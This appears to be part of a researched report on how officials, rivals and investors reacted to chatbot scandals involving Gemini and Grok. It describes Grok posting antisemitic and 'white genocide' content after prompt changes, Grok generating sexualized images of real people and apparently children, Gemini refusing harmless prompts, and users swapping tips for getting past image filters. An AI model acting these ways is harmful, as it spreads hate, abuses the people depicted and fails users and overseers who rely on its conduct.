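|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft limits the length of chats | The model itself | Voluntary change | Stated |
| Bing stops discussing feelings and its internal name | The model itself | Voluntary change | Plausible |
| OpenAI promises changes to ChatGPT | A named other developer | Voluntary change | Merely later in time |
| Google caps conversations with Bard | A named other developer | Voluntary change | Plausible |
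| Bennet questions five companies | Named other developers | Criticism | Stated |
| Open letter asks for a pause | All developers | Criticism | Merely later in time |
| Italy restricts ChatGPT | A named other developer | Enforceable order | Merely later in time |

Bard's cap is the closest thing to a broad reaction, because the only binding measure in the table has no demonstrated connection to Sydney, and Bennet's letter, which does have one, was not binding. If Google adopted the cap because of Sydney, one chatbot's misbehavior changed how a direct competitor built its product, without a regulator's involvement. If Google adopted it because of its own testing, the documented reaction did not spread beyond Microsoft.

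## Google's Gemini, 2024

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to Gemini, the chatbot it had launched as Bard. By the end of the month, Gemini had caused two scandals. It drew historical figures with the wrong ethnicity, and it gave an answer about Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, that an Indian minister called illegal.

The reactions spread at very different speeds. India's government took a week to turn its complaint about the Modi answer into demands on eight platforms, and it withdrew the strictest demand two weeks later. The images at first led to changes only in Google's own product. Seventeen months later, the US president gave them as a reason for an order that set conditions for every company selling language models to federal agencies.

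### Founding Fathers and Vikings

Users who asked Gemini for pictures of the US Founding Fathers got Black and Asian men, and its pictures of Vikings were ethnically diverse, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). Complaints spread on social media, and on February 22 Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people.

Google couldn't blame hostile users, as Microsoft had done with Tay, because people had only asked for ordinary historical scenes. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had built the feature on the image model Imagen 2 and tuned it, partly to show a range of people. Someone who asks for football players may well want a mix of ethnicities, but the tuning didn't account for requests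 where a mix would be wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

Raghavan described the Gemini app as "separate from Search, our underlying AI models, and our other products". This was an attempt to limit the damage, and it had some technical basis, since if the fault came from tuning one feature, there was no reason to expect it in Search. The distinction was a weaker answer to critics who blamed Google's judgment or politics, because the same company makes all of these products. Raghavan also called false statements a known problem with all language models, so he blamed one app for the images but treated unreliability in general as a problem for the whole industry.

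On February 26, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, said he expected the feature back within a couple of weeks, but it took six months. In August, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that pictures of people would return with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only in English and only for subscribers and business customers. NBC Los Angeles reported that the new version would not make photorealistic images of identifiable people, depictions of minors, or very violent or sexual scenes. None of those limits concerns historical accuracy, so Google apparently used the pause to deal with other risks too.

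### Share prices as a measure of spread

Investors' reactions are a useful check because they don't depend on what officials or rival companies choose to announce. If investors had taken the images as a sign that customers or governments would turn against AI in general, they should have sold shares in other AI companies as well as in Alphabet, Google's parent. If they had instead expected customers to leave Google for its competitors, the competitors' shares should have held steady or risen.

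Alphabet's shares fell 5.4% in the days after the pause, cutting its market value by about $97 billion, according to Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*. Over the same days, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 0.3%, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 0.6%. Alphabet is in both indexes, so its fall contributed to theirs.

Most of the loss came on Monday, February 26. Nairametrics (2024) reported that Alphabet fell by a larger percentage that day than any other S&P 500 company worth more than $50 billion. That group includes Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta.

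The figures for individual rivals are less complete. Convex's *Microsoft (MSFT) in 2024* reports that Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, gained 2.4% over February, but a monthly figure is little help in judging the days that matter. Newser's *Bumble Tumbles, Bitcoin Surges* (2024) reports that on February 28, Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, fell 1.3% while Alphabet fell 1.8%. Technology shares generally had a bad day, and one day's movement can have many causes, so Nvidia's fall may not have been spillover.

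Ben Reitzes of Melius Research warned that the episode could make Google look like "an unreliable source for AI" and create an opening for competitors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google's AI offerings*. The same article attributed the fall in Alphabet's shares to fears for Google's search business. Raghavan had said that Gemini was separate from Search, but this evidently did not reassure everyone. The damage spread more within Google than beyond it.

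Share prices are an incomplete measure. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of Google's closest competitors in chatbots, had no publicly traded shares. Share prices also reflect expected profits, so a rule that annoyed every AI company but cost none of them much would hardly affect them. Nothing in the figures suggests that investors foresaw the presidential order of 2025.

### The Modi answer and India's two advisories

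Gemini's text answers caused the other scandal. When asked whether Modi was a fascist, Gemini replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", according to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that Gemini gave more evasive answers to the same question about Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The difference infuriated some Indian journalists.

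One of them pointed it out on X to Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's junior minister for information technology. He replied on February 23, less than 12 hours later, that Gemini had directly violated India's rules for online platforms and several provisions of its criminal code. The Wire struggled to see how. The rule he cited requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep users from sharing unlawful material, including patently false information, but Gemini had reported an accusation that had been made.

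Gemini's answer about Modi, unlike its images of Vikings, may have been accurate. The better complaint was that Gemini treated politicians unequally. The answer still counts as an incident because a government publicly condemned it.

On March 1, the ministry sent platforms an advisory telling them not to let their AI tools spread unlawful content, show bias or threaten the integrity of elections. The most contentious demand was that they get the government's "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models in India. The text defined neither "under-tested" nor "unreliable", and every language model makes mistakes, so a strict official could have applied the demand to almost any chatbot.

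One sentence from Google's chatbot had led to the advisory, which went to eight services: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google (for Gemini), Twitter, Snap, Microsoft (for OpenAI's products) and the Indian company ShareChat.

Smaller companies feared that the advisory covered them too. Bindu Reddy, the chief executive of Abacus.AI, complained that a company would need approval even to deploy a small open-source model. Pratik Desai, whose startup was training a model to recognize crop pests and diseases, called the news "terrible and demotivating". On March 4, Chandrasekhar wrote on X that the advisory was aimed at large platforms and that startups would not need permission. But the advisory itself made no such exception, and datenschutz notizen pointed out that a minister's posts are not legal instruments.

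The ministry replaced the advisory on March 15. The table compares the two versions.

| Provision | March 1 | March 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission for under-tested or unreliable models | Required | Dropped |
| Label warning that a model's output may be unreliable | Required | Kept |
| Pop-up through which users acknowledge the warning | Included | Kept |
| Embedded data that identifies who made a possible deepfake | Required | Kept, and extended to anyone who alters it |
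| Duty to keep users from sharing unlawful content | Required | Kept in similar form |
| Time to comply | 15 days | Immediate |

The Wire gives slightly different original timing, saying platforms had to comply at once and report what they had done within 15 days.

Neither version of the advisory had much legal force. Advisories in India usually explain existing law, and the ministry cited no law that allowed it to demand approval for AI models. At least 17 court petitions were challenging the platform rules that the advisories relied on. But the ministry threatened penalties under existing law, and its minister had just accused Google of breaking the criminal code. A company with hundreds of millions of Indian users might have complied without waiting for a court to decide whether it had to.

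The evidence linking the advisory to Gemini is strong but not conclusive. The advisory came a week after the minister's accusation and relied on the same rule. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, also presents it as a follow-up to Gemini's answer about Modi. But Chandrasekhar had already said on February 20 that India would publish draft AI regulations by June or July. A national election was approaching, and several of the advisory's provisions dealt with deepfakes, which were unrelated to Gemini's answer. The answer probably hastened a policy India was already preparing and made it harsher.

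Krutrim, an Indian chatbot launched shortly before, also gave inaccurate and invented answers, but the Internet Governance Project notes that it attracted much less attention than Gemini. If the government had mainly been worried about unreliability, Krutrim should have caused similar alarm. That Gemini offended the prime minister's supporters before an election seems to have mattered more.

### From one image tool to every federal vendor

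On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order that refers to Gemini's image failure without naming Google. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), opens with a section that condemns diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a destructive ideology in AI. Its leading example is "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, including the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. These details match Gemini's failure, and Michigan Public connects the example to Google. A White House fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), repeats the example.

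Raghavan had blamed the images on tuning that failed to allow for exceptions, a fault in a single feature. Trump's order instead attributes them to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy. This explanation justifies a rule for every company, since any company's models could contain an ideology. The evidence for it is weak. Scholars told Michigan Public there was no proof that any major chatbot had been intentionally designed to give liberal answers.

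Two more examples in the order concern other unnamed models. One refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. This suggests that criticism of image generators went beyond the one that drew the Vikings, although the order identifies neither the model nor its developer. The order also doesn't show whether rivals corrected their own image generators after February 2024. They had good reason to check, because any developer that tunes a model for variety can overdo it.

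The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking:** the model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledges uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the model does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and its developer does not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

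A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing information such as its system prompt to the agency. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

The rule does not cover what companies sell to the public. A developer can avoid it by giving up federal customers, but that would be expensive. In the same month, the Defense Department awarded contracts to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and xAI's was worth up to $200 million. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations, suggested that companies might make separate "anti-woke" versions of their chatbots for the government. The order could then change the chatbots sold to agencies without affecting the ones everyone else uses.

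On December 11, 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. His memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to include the principles as contract terms in every new request for a language model. Vendors must supply at least a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

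The memo's requirements are mandatory for language models, but for tools that generate images or voices, agencies need only use the memo as a guide to what documents to request, "where practicable". A federal agency could therefore face a stricter duty when it buys a text chatbot than when it buys an image generator with the flaw that caused the Gemini scandal.

Agencies have since applied the order with varying strictness. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to its contracting officers, contains one of the tougher clauses. Contractors must test their systems for bias, including with pairs of prompts that should get equivalent answers, and correct any systematic bias at their own expense. If they don't do so in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or terminate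 the contract. The clause also applies to subcontractors at every level, so a developer may have to comply even if it doesn't deal directly with the department.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, started in the same direction and then revised its terms. Its March 2026 draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance. The June draft required them to ensure it outright (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). It also dropped DEI as the named example of a forbidden dogma.

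*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the data analysis company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule and called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for other companies' models. A contractors' coalition argued that its members could not guarantee the neutrality of models they did not control. These companies had no connection to Gemini's images, which suggests that the rule's effects extended well beyond that incident.

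GSA's final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It applies when the government buys AI, not when a contractor only uses AI internally, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on building in partisan judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models factual and objective. The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor's share of the removal costs can't exceed 25% of the affected order.

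The Pentagon kept the original principles. In an October 20 memo, its head of contracting policy called compliance mandatory and provided sample contract language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes this language as adaptable to the risk of each purchase.

These documents establish what vendors must promise. They don't reveal whether any developer has changed a model to keep the promise.

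It is also hard to say how much Gemini influenced the order. Trump had been dismantling DEI programs across the government since January 2025, and the fact sheet presents the order as part of that campaign. He might well have signed something similar without the Gemini images, but they gave his administration a vivid example that the public already knew. Michigan Public observes that conservative activists seized on Gemini's images, while few right-wing commentators responded to Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. How far a reaction spreads may depend as much on the incident's political usefulness as on its seriousness.

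### Two failures, two scores

The table for the images leaves out Alphabet's fall in value because the force scale covers only demands, and investors who sell shares are not demanding anything.

| Reaction to the images | Reach | Force | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google pauses pictures of people | The model itself | Voluntary change | Stated |
| Google restores them with a newer model | The model itself | Voluntary change | Stated |
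| Trump's order sets conditions for language models sold to the government | All developers that sell to federal agencies | Enforceable order | Stated, as one example among several |
| Agencies write the conditions into contracts | All developers that sell to those agencies | Enforceable order | Stated, but only through the order |

The order is a much clearer case of a broad reaction than anything that followed Tay or Sydney. Companies that had nothing to do with the images must now accept contract terms that the government justified partly by citing those images.

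| Reaction to the Modi answer | Reach | Force | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekhar accuses Google of breaking the law | The model itself | Criticism | Stated |
| The March 1 advisory demands permission for some models | All developers in its text, large platforms after the clarification | Worded as an order, but doubtful in law | Plausible |
| The March 15 advisory keeps the labels and drops permission | All developers in its text | Worded as an order, but doubtful in law | Plausible |

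India's reaction is harder to classify. It reached OpenAI and others within a week, but it would count as broad only if one of them had sought permission, added labels or otherwise changed its product because of the advisories. The permission requirement lasted two weeks, which left developers little time to act on it. The labeling requirement survived, so it is more likely to have had a lasting effect on other developers.

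## Grok's extremist posts, 2025

Grok caused two scandals on X within two months. In May 2025 it inserted remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on other subjects, and in July it praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. xAI attributed both episodes to the instructions given to Grok rather than to the underlying model.

Officials in Turkey, Poland, Brussels and Washington reacted to the July posts, and all directed their demands at xAI or X. Six days after the worst posts, the US Defense Department announced contracts with xAI and three of its rivals.

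### The "white genocide" remarks

Users on X can tag Grok in a post, and it replies in public. On May 14, many of those replies turned to South Africa regardless of the question. Someone who asked why business software is hard to replace might get an answer about attacks on white farmers and the song "Kill the Boer", according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

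xAI explained in a statement that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The new text told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever wrote it had bypassed the company's review process for such changes.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that anyone could inspect each change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompts without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

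xAI didn't name the person or publish the offending instruction. Many people were suspicious of the subject, because Musk had promoted similar claims himself and the Trump administration had just resettled a group of white South Africans in the United States. There was also a precedent. In February, X users had discovered that someone had manipulated Grok so that it wouldn't name Musk when asked who spreads misinformation, as PolitiFact reports.

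An unauthorized edit at one company is weak evidence about other companies' chatbots. But any developer has the same weakness if a single employee can rewrite the prompt its chatbot follows, and VentureBeat described this as a problem with large language models generally.

### Sixteen hours in July

xAI's technical account of the July posts survives in full on a Dutch-titled web page, *Groks instructies*. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code that feeds into Grok's X account added a set of old instructions to the prompt. xAI then tested the instructions to find out which ones did the damage, and blamed three:

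- Grok should not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering.
- It should reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

According to xAI, these lines together made Grok prioritize fitting into a thread over its other values. If earlier posts in the thread contained hate speech, Grok tended to produce more of it. xAI disabled the chatbot on X at 3:13 p.m. on July 8, about 16 hours after the update. It then deleted the old instructions, simulated the threads that had triggered the hateful replies, and added monitoring and pre-release checks.

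Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users and too easy to manipulate, according to Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025). Like Microsoft's account of Tay, his explanation shifted some of the blame to users.

The old code may not fully explain the posts. PolitiFact reports that xAI changed Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI removed that line on July 8, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Stieffatre's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* dates some of the antisemitic posts to that same weekend, before the faulty update. If those dates are right, the old code cannot have caused those posts, and xAI's deliberate change is a likelier cause.

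The immediate trigger was text that only xAI used. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he wasn't surprised, because developers first train all such models on unfiltered material from the internet, and the changes to Grok seemed to have made it more likely to reproduce the toxic part. If he is right, a careless prompt could produce something similar in a rival's chatbot, and that would be worth testing even if nobody demanded it.

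Grok 4, the model Musk announced the day after the posts, soon had related problems. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral meme about the July posts and called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. On July 15 xAI announced that it had changed the prompt, and Willison found a new line telling Grok to base its responses on independent analysis. Publicity about the July posts had reached the next model through web search, though xAI may have been right about the code when it said that the faulty update affected no other service built on its models.

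### What the Turkish court blocked

Reports from Turkey on July 9 disagreed about how much of Grok a court had blocked. Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses* reported a nationwide ban, based on a statement by Ankara's chief prosecutor that a court had approved one and sent it to the telecommunications regulator. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reported that the court had blocked only some of Grok's content. Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, the transport and infrastructure minister, said Turkey had not yet imposed a total ban but would if necessary.

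A later article, Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*, largely resolves the conflict by describing two orders. One banned Grok entirely, but nobody carried it out. The other, which an Ankara criminal court issued on July 9, blocked 50 of Grok's posts. X removed some of these and blocked others in Turkey.

In September 2025, a Turkish court ordered a block on Grok's entire X account. Nobody has enforced the order, according to an August 2026 analysis described in the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*. Bianet had pointed out in July 2025 that Grok was so deeply integrated into X that blocking one without affecting the other might be impossible. That integration may have protected Grok from the full ban.

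The Turkish authorities cited insults to President Erdoğan, to modern Turkey's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and to religious values, rather than the praise of Hitler. Turkish law makes such insults a crime punishable by up to four years in prison. Courts and agencies there also routinely block online material, including more than 232,000 websites and domain names in 2025, so an order like this one did not require new alarm about AI.

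According to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye launches probe into X's Grok, threatens full access ban* (2025), the Grok probe was Turkey's first official investigation of any chatbot since ChatGPT launched. Uraloğlu argued that AI is software that acts within the permissions people give it, so it is unacceptable for it to insult people on request. His argument would apply to any developer, but the authorities made demands only of X.

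### Poland's letter and the Commission's response

On July 9, Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister and digital minister, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology. He asked the European Commission to open an investigation under the DSA and to take all necessary measures to prevent further abuses. He suspected that xAI had produced the offensive behavior deliberately, citing the instruction about politically incorrect statements.

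Grok also insulted Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk, Reuters reported. The German lawmaker Ralf Stegner called for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Europe's Clash With Musk's xAI Escalates on Grok's Rants* (2025).

On July 10 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that the Commission had received the letter and said it would respond in due course. Four days later the Commission called in representatives of xAI for a "technical meeting" on July 15, as Kolodny reported in *Musk's xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok's 'horrific' antisemitic posts*. The press reports don't describe the meeting's outcome.

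The next documented step came two months later, on September 19, when the Commission sent X a formal request for information about Grok that included questions about the antisemitic posts, according to a Commission press release that IT-Online reprinted. In November, after more hate speech from Grok, Regnier called its output "appalling" and said the Commission was again in touch with X, as Foo reported in *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (2025).

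On December 5, the Commission fined X €120 million for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and restricting researchers' access to data. The fine came from an investigation it had opened in 2023 and had nothing to do with Grok.

Poland's Gawkowski had asked for an investigation in July 2025, and the Commission opened a formal one into Grok on January 26, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). By then the main concern was Grok's sexualized images, and the full press release mentions the antisemitic posts only as background. Those posts may still matter, because Virkkunen told Euronews (2026) that the Commission was also analyzing other risks linked to Grok.

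### Why EU law pointed at X

The Commission dealt with Grok's behavior through X, the social network that carried it, because the DSA requires X to manage risks such as the spread of illegal content or threats to fundamental rights. X has this duty because the Commission has designated it a very large platform. Before X adds a feature that could critically change those risks, it must send the Commission a separate risk assessment.

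These duties do not apply to a chatbot merely because it is a chatbot, so the Commission had to establish how Grok and X worked together. Regnier told reporters that Grok was "definitely integrated" into the platform, according to The Times of Israel. That integration made Grok's posts a risk that X had to manage. xAI already owned X, so the companies were hardly separate.

The legal question was whether X had managed its own risks, so the answer would not apply to a rival's chatbot on the rival's own website. The Commission could have put similar questions to any other designated platform with a built-in chatbot. But a search of press coverage and official statements found no regulator, in the EU or elsewhere, that questioned another developer because of these posts.

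Some politicians wanted a wider discussion. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, urged the Commission to open a formal inquiry into Grok and said the case raised concerns about the governance of generative AI across the EU (quoted in Swindle, *Twitter AI's Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting*). The DSA gave the Commission a quick way to act on Grok, but not on the wider governance of generative AI.

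### Letters from Congress

On July 11 a bipartisan group of US House members wrote to Musk. They described Grok's posts as the latest example of X's "long and troubling record" of letting antisemitism spread, according to *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm*, a release from Rep. Gottheimer's office. They thus treated the posts as a problem with Musk's company more than with chatbots.

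A second letter, from more than a dozen lawmakers, went to Musk on July 22 (Axios, *Lawmakers press Musk on Grok's antisemitic language*, 2025). In the letter, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Senators Rosen and Lankford (2025) asked whether xAI's tests before the May 14 and July 4 updates had shown any sign that Grok might become antisemitic and, if so, why xAI had released the updates. Any developer could usefully answer such questions, but these senators wrote only to xAI, whereas Bennet had written to five companies after Sydney.

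The broader remarks were only warnings. Jonathan Greenblatt, the head of the Anti-Defamation League, said the incident highlighted the risk of antisemitism spreading through social media and AI chatbots. Jewish Insider reported that Representative Tom Suozzi praised xAI's reply to the lawmakers as thorough but added that AI companies in general must be vigilant about bigoted outputs.

### The Defense Department contract

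On July 14, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to develop AI agents for military and administrative work. The published terms did not give xAI a smaller award than its rivals or add new conditions for any of the four companies.

This is weaker evidence of official indifference than it looks. The Pentagon had announced OpenAI's award in June, before the posts, according to *AI Giants Get $800 Million Defense Department Contracts*, and it had probably chosen xAI before July 8 too. Still, it went ahead with xAI's announcement when it could have delayed it by a few weeks.

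Later in July, a group of Jewish House Democrats questioned the xAI contract in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025) reports that they were worried about Musk's possible influence on the program and about unresolved problems behind the posts. They objected to xAI's award but not to the other three.

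At a later hearing, Senator Jacky Rosen pressed Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, about federal agencies' use of Grok. According to her office, he would not directly commit to keeping it out of the agencies (*During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit*). Senator Jon Ossoff and several colleagues then opened an inquiry into the Defense Department's use of Grok, citing both the fake sexual images and the antisemitism (Sen. Ossoff's office, *Sen. Ossoff, Colleagues Launch Inquiry into Department of Defense's Use of AI*).

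About two weeks after Grok praised Hitler, Trump issued an order on "woke" AI that set conditions for every federal AI vendor. The order's leading example, however, was images generated by Gemini.

### How rivals set themselves apart

Researchers at two rival companies publicly criticized xAI. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety completely irresponsible, and Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called it reckless. Barak wrote on X that he had hesitated to comment on a competitor but that the matter was "not about competition". Al-Sibai collected their posts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*.

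Their main complaint was that xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card, a developer's public report on how it tested a model and what it found. Barak listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as developers that publish such reports. Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI also had problems but said they at least did something to assess safety before release and documented it.

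Criticism like this, even if sincere, distances the researchers who make it from the incident. If Grok misbehaved because chatbots are hard to control, every developer is under suspicion. But if the cause was that xAI skipped a step everyone else takes, other developers look safer by comparison, and the obvious remedy is for xAI to catch up.

There is good evidence that the distinction reached Congress. Marks, who worked for a rival of xAI, wrote that the company had launched Grok 4 "without any documentation of their safety testing", in breach of practices that other major laboratories follow. The statement from Sen. Hickenlooper's office about the senators' letter repeats that passage almost word for word and adds OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies that follow the practice, so the argument for treating xAI as the exception apparently came from Marks.

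The argument doesn't fit the July 8 posts very well. xAI said the fault was independent of the model and came from instructions that an update added to a chatbot already in use. A system card describes tests run on a model before release, so even a perfect one would probably not have revealed the mistake. The fact that OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards therefore doesn't prove that they would have avoided it.

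xAI also differed less from other developers than posts on X suggested. Nolan (2025) notes in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that Google and OpenAI had both released models before publishing the reports on them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, denied that the company had done no testing, though he gave no results. The Future of Life Institute found in a summer 2025 review that all the major developers lacked robust safety strategies.

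xAI had nevertheless made a promise it could be held to. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined other developers in committing to be open about its models' capabilities and risks.

Barak did admit one shared problem, writing that Grok's new companion mode amplified the worst issues "we currently have" with emotional dependence. But he and Marks were both writing as individuals, and neither announced a change at his own company because of Grok. Their employers may have run private tests after the Hitler posts.

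### How the two episodes score

In the table, X counts as another xAI product because the two belonged to the same group. Letters from members of Congress, such as Bennet's, count as criticism.

| Reaction | Reach | Force | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI publishes Grok's prompts and tightens review after the May remarks | The model itself | Voluntary change | Stated |
| xAI disables Grok on X in July and deletes the old instructions | The model itself | Voluntary change | Stated |
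| xAI changes Grok 4's prompt | The developer's other products | Voluntary change | Plausible |
| Turkish court blocks 50 posts | The model itself | Enforceable order | Stated |
| Turkish court bans Grok | The model itself | Enforceable order, never carried out | Stated |
| Poland asks for an investigation of X | The developer's other products | Criticism | Stated |
| European Commission meets xAI and questions X | The developer's other products | Inquiry | Stated |
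| Members of Congress write to Musk | The developer's other products | Criticism | Stated |
| Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticize xAI | The developer's other products | Criticism | Plausible |
| Greenblatt, Gozi and Suozzi raise concerns about AI in general | All developers | Criticism | Stated |

The reaction was narrow, although it involved more governments than the reactions to Tay or Sydney did. Musk's reputation may partly explain the narrowness. EU officials had been investigating X for a year and a half, and members of Congress already had a list of complaints about it, so Grok's posts fitted an existing dispute with one owner. The same posts from a company with a better record would have been harder to explain as part of a dispute with its owner, and might have raised more doubts about chatbots in general.

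## Grok's sexualized images, 2025–2026

In the last week of December 2025, X filled with requests for Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results in public. The scandal is the closest available comparison with Grok's extremist posts of July 2025, because both involved the same company and chatbot. Reactions to the images went much further: officials had made demands only of xAI and X in July, but after the images Britain and the EU both passed laws that apply to other companies' AI systems.

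### Photo editing with few limits

*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that xAI opened image generation and editing to all Grok users in December 2025. Users only had to supply a photograph and a few words. Many asked for women in bikinis, and some of the pictures appeared to show children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images that Grok made and X spread at 23,000 or more.

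xAI had attributed the July posts to old instructions that came back by mistake. The images are harder to explain as an accident. According to a lawsuit that Virginia later filed, Grok's published system prompt told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. The company advertised a "spicy mode". Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, Vergnolle writes.

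In January, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying users. On January 15, Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, said X had reported taking measures to keep Grok's account from making intimate images of people. Virginia argues that the payment rule merely made the abuse profitable, and that users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok produced sexualized images even when users told it that the subjects had not consented.

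xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames "bad actors" who found ways to misuse the tool and says it tightened its protections promptly.

### The senators' letter to six platforms

On January 13, 2026, eight US senators wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Meta, X, TikTok, Snap and Reddit. The letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) describes the requests to Grok. It also draws on a WIRED report about people who used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photos of clothed women into bikini pictures. In one case, a Reddit user asked for a woman's sari to be replaced with a bikini, and another user did it.

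The senators chose companies that host images rather than chatbot makers, though several recipients do both. OpenAI did not get a letter, although the WIRED report was partly about its chatbot. Reddit got one because users had used the site to trade pictures and tips for evading filters. Two of the nine questions were directly about AI tools, covering the companies' policies on chatbots and image generators and safeguards against creating such pictures. Most of the others were about finding and removing images and stopping people from making money from them.

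The letter gave the companies until January 29 to answer and asked them to preserve their records. It was broader than the letters members of Congress sent after the July posts, which all went to Musk or concerned his companies. But it did not compel a reply, so it counts as criticism.

### Britain's promise to cover every chatbot

Ofcom contacted X about the images on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law that requires online services to protect users from illegal content. On February 3, Ofcom (2026) said the law did not let it investigate how the standalone version of Grok created illegal images.

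The act covers services through which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. It does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. X is a social network, so Ofcom could investigate what the company did about pictures that spread there. If someone made the same picture in Grok's own app, Ofcom generally had no power over its creation. It could require age checks if the picture was pornographic, but these would not protect the person depicted, only children who might see it.

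On February 16, Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to "shut a legal loophole" and make "all AI chatbot providers" follow the act's rules on illegal content. DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026) presents the promise as a response to the backlash against Grok. According to a Financial Times report quoted by CREATe, the plan would cover chatbots including Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

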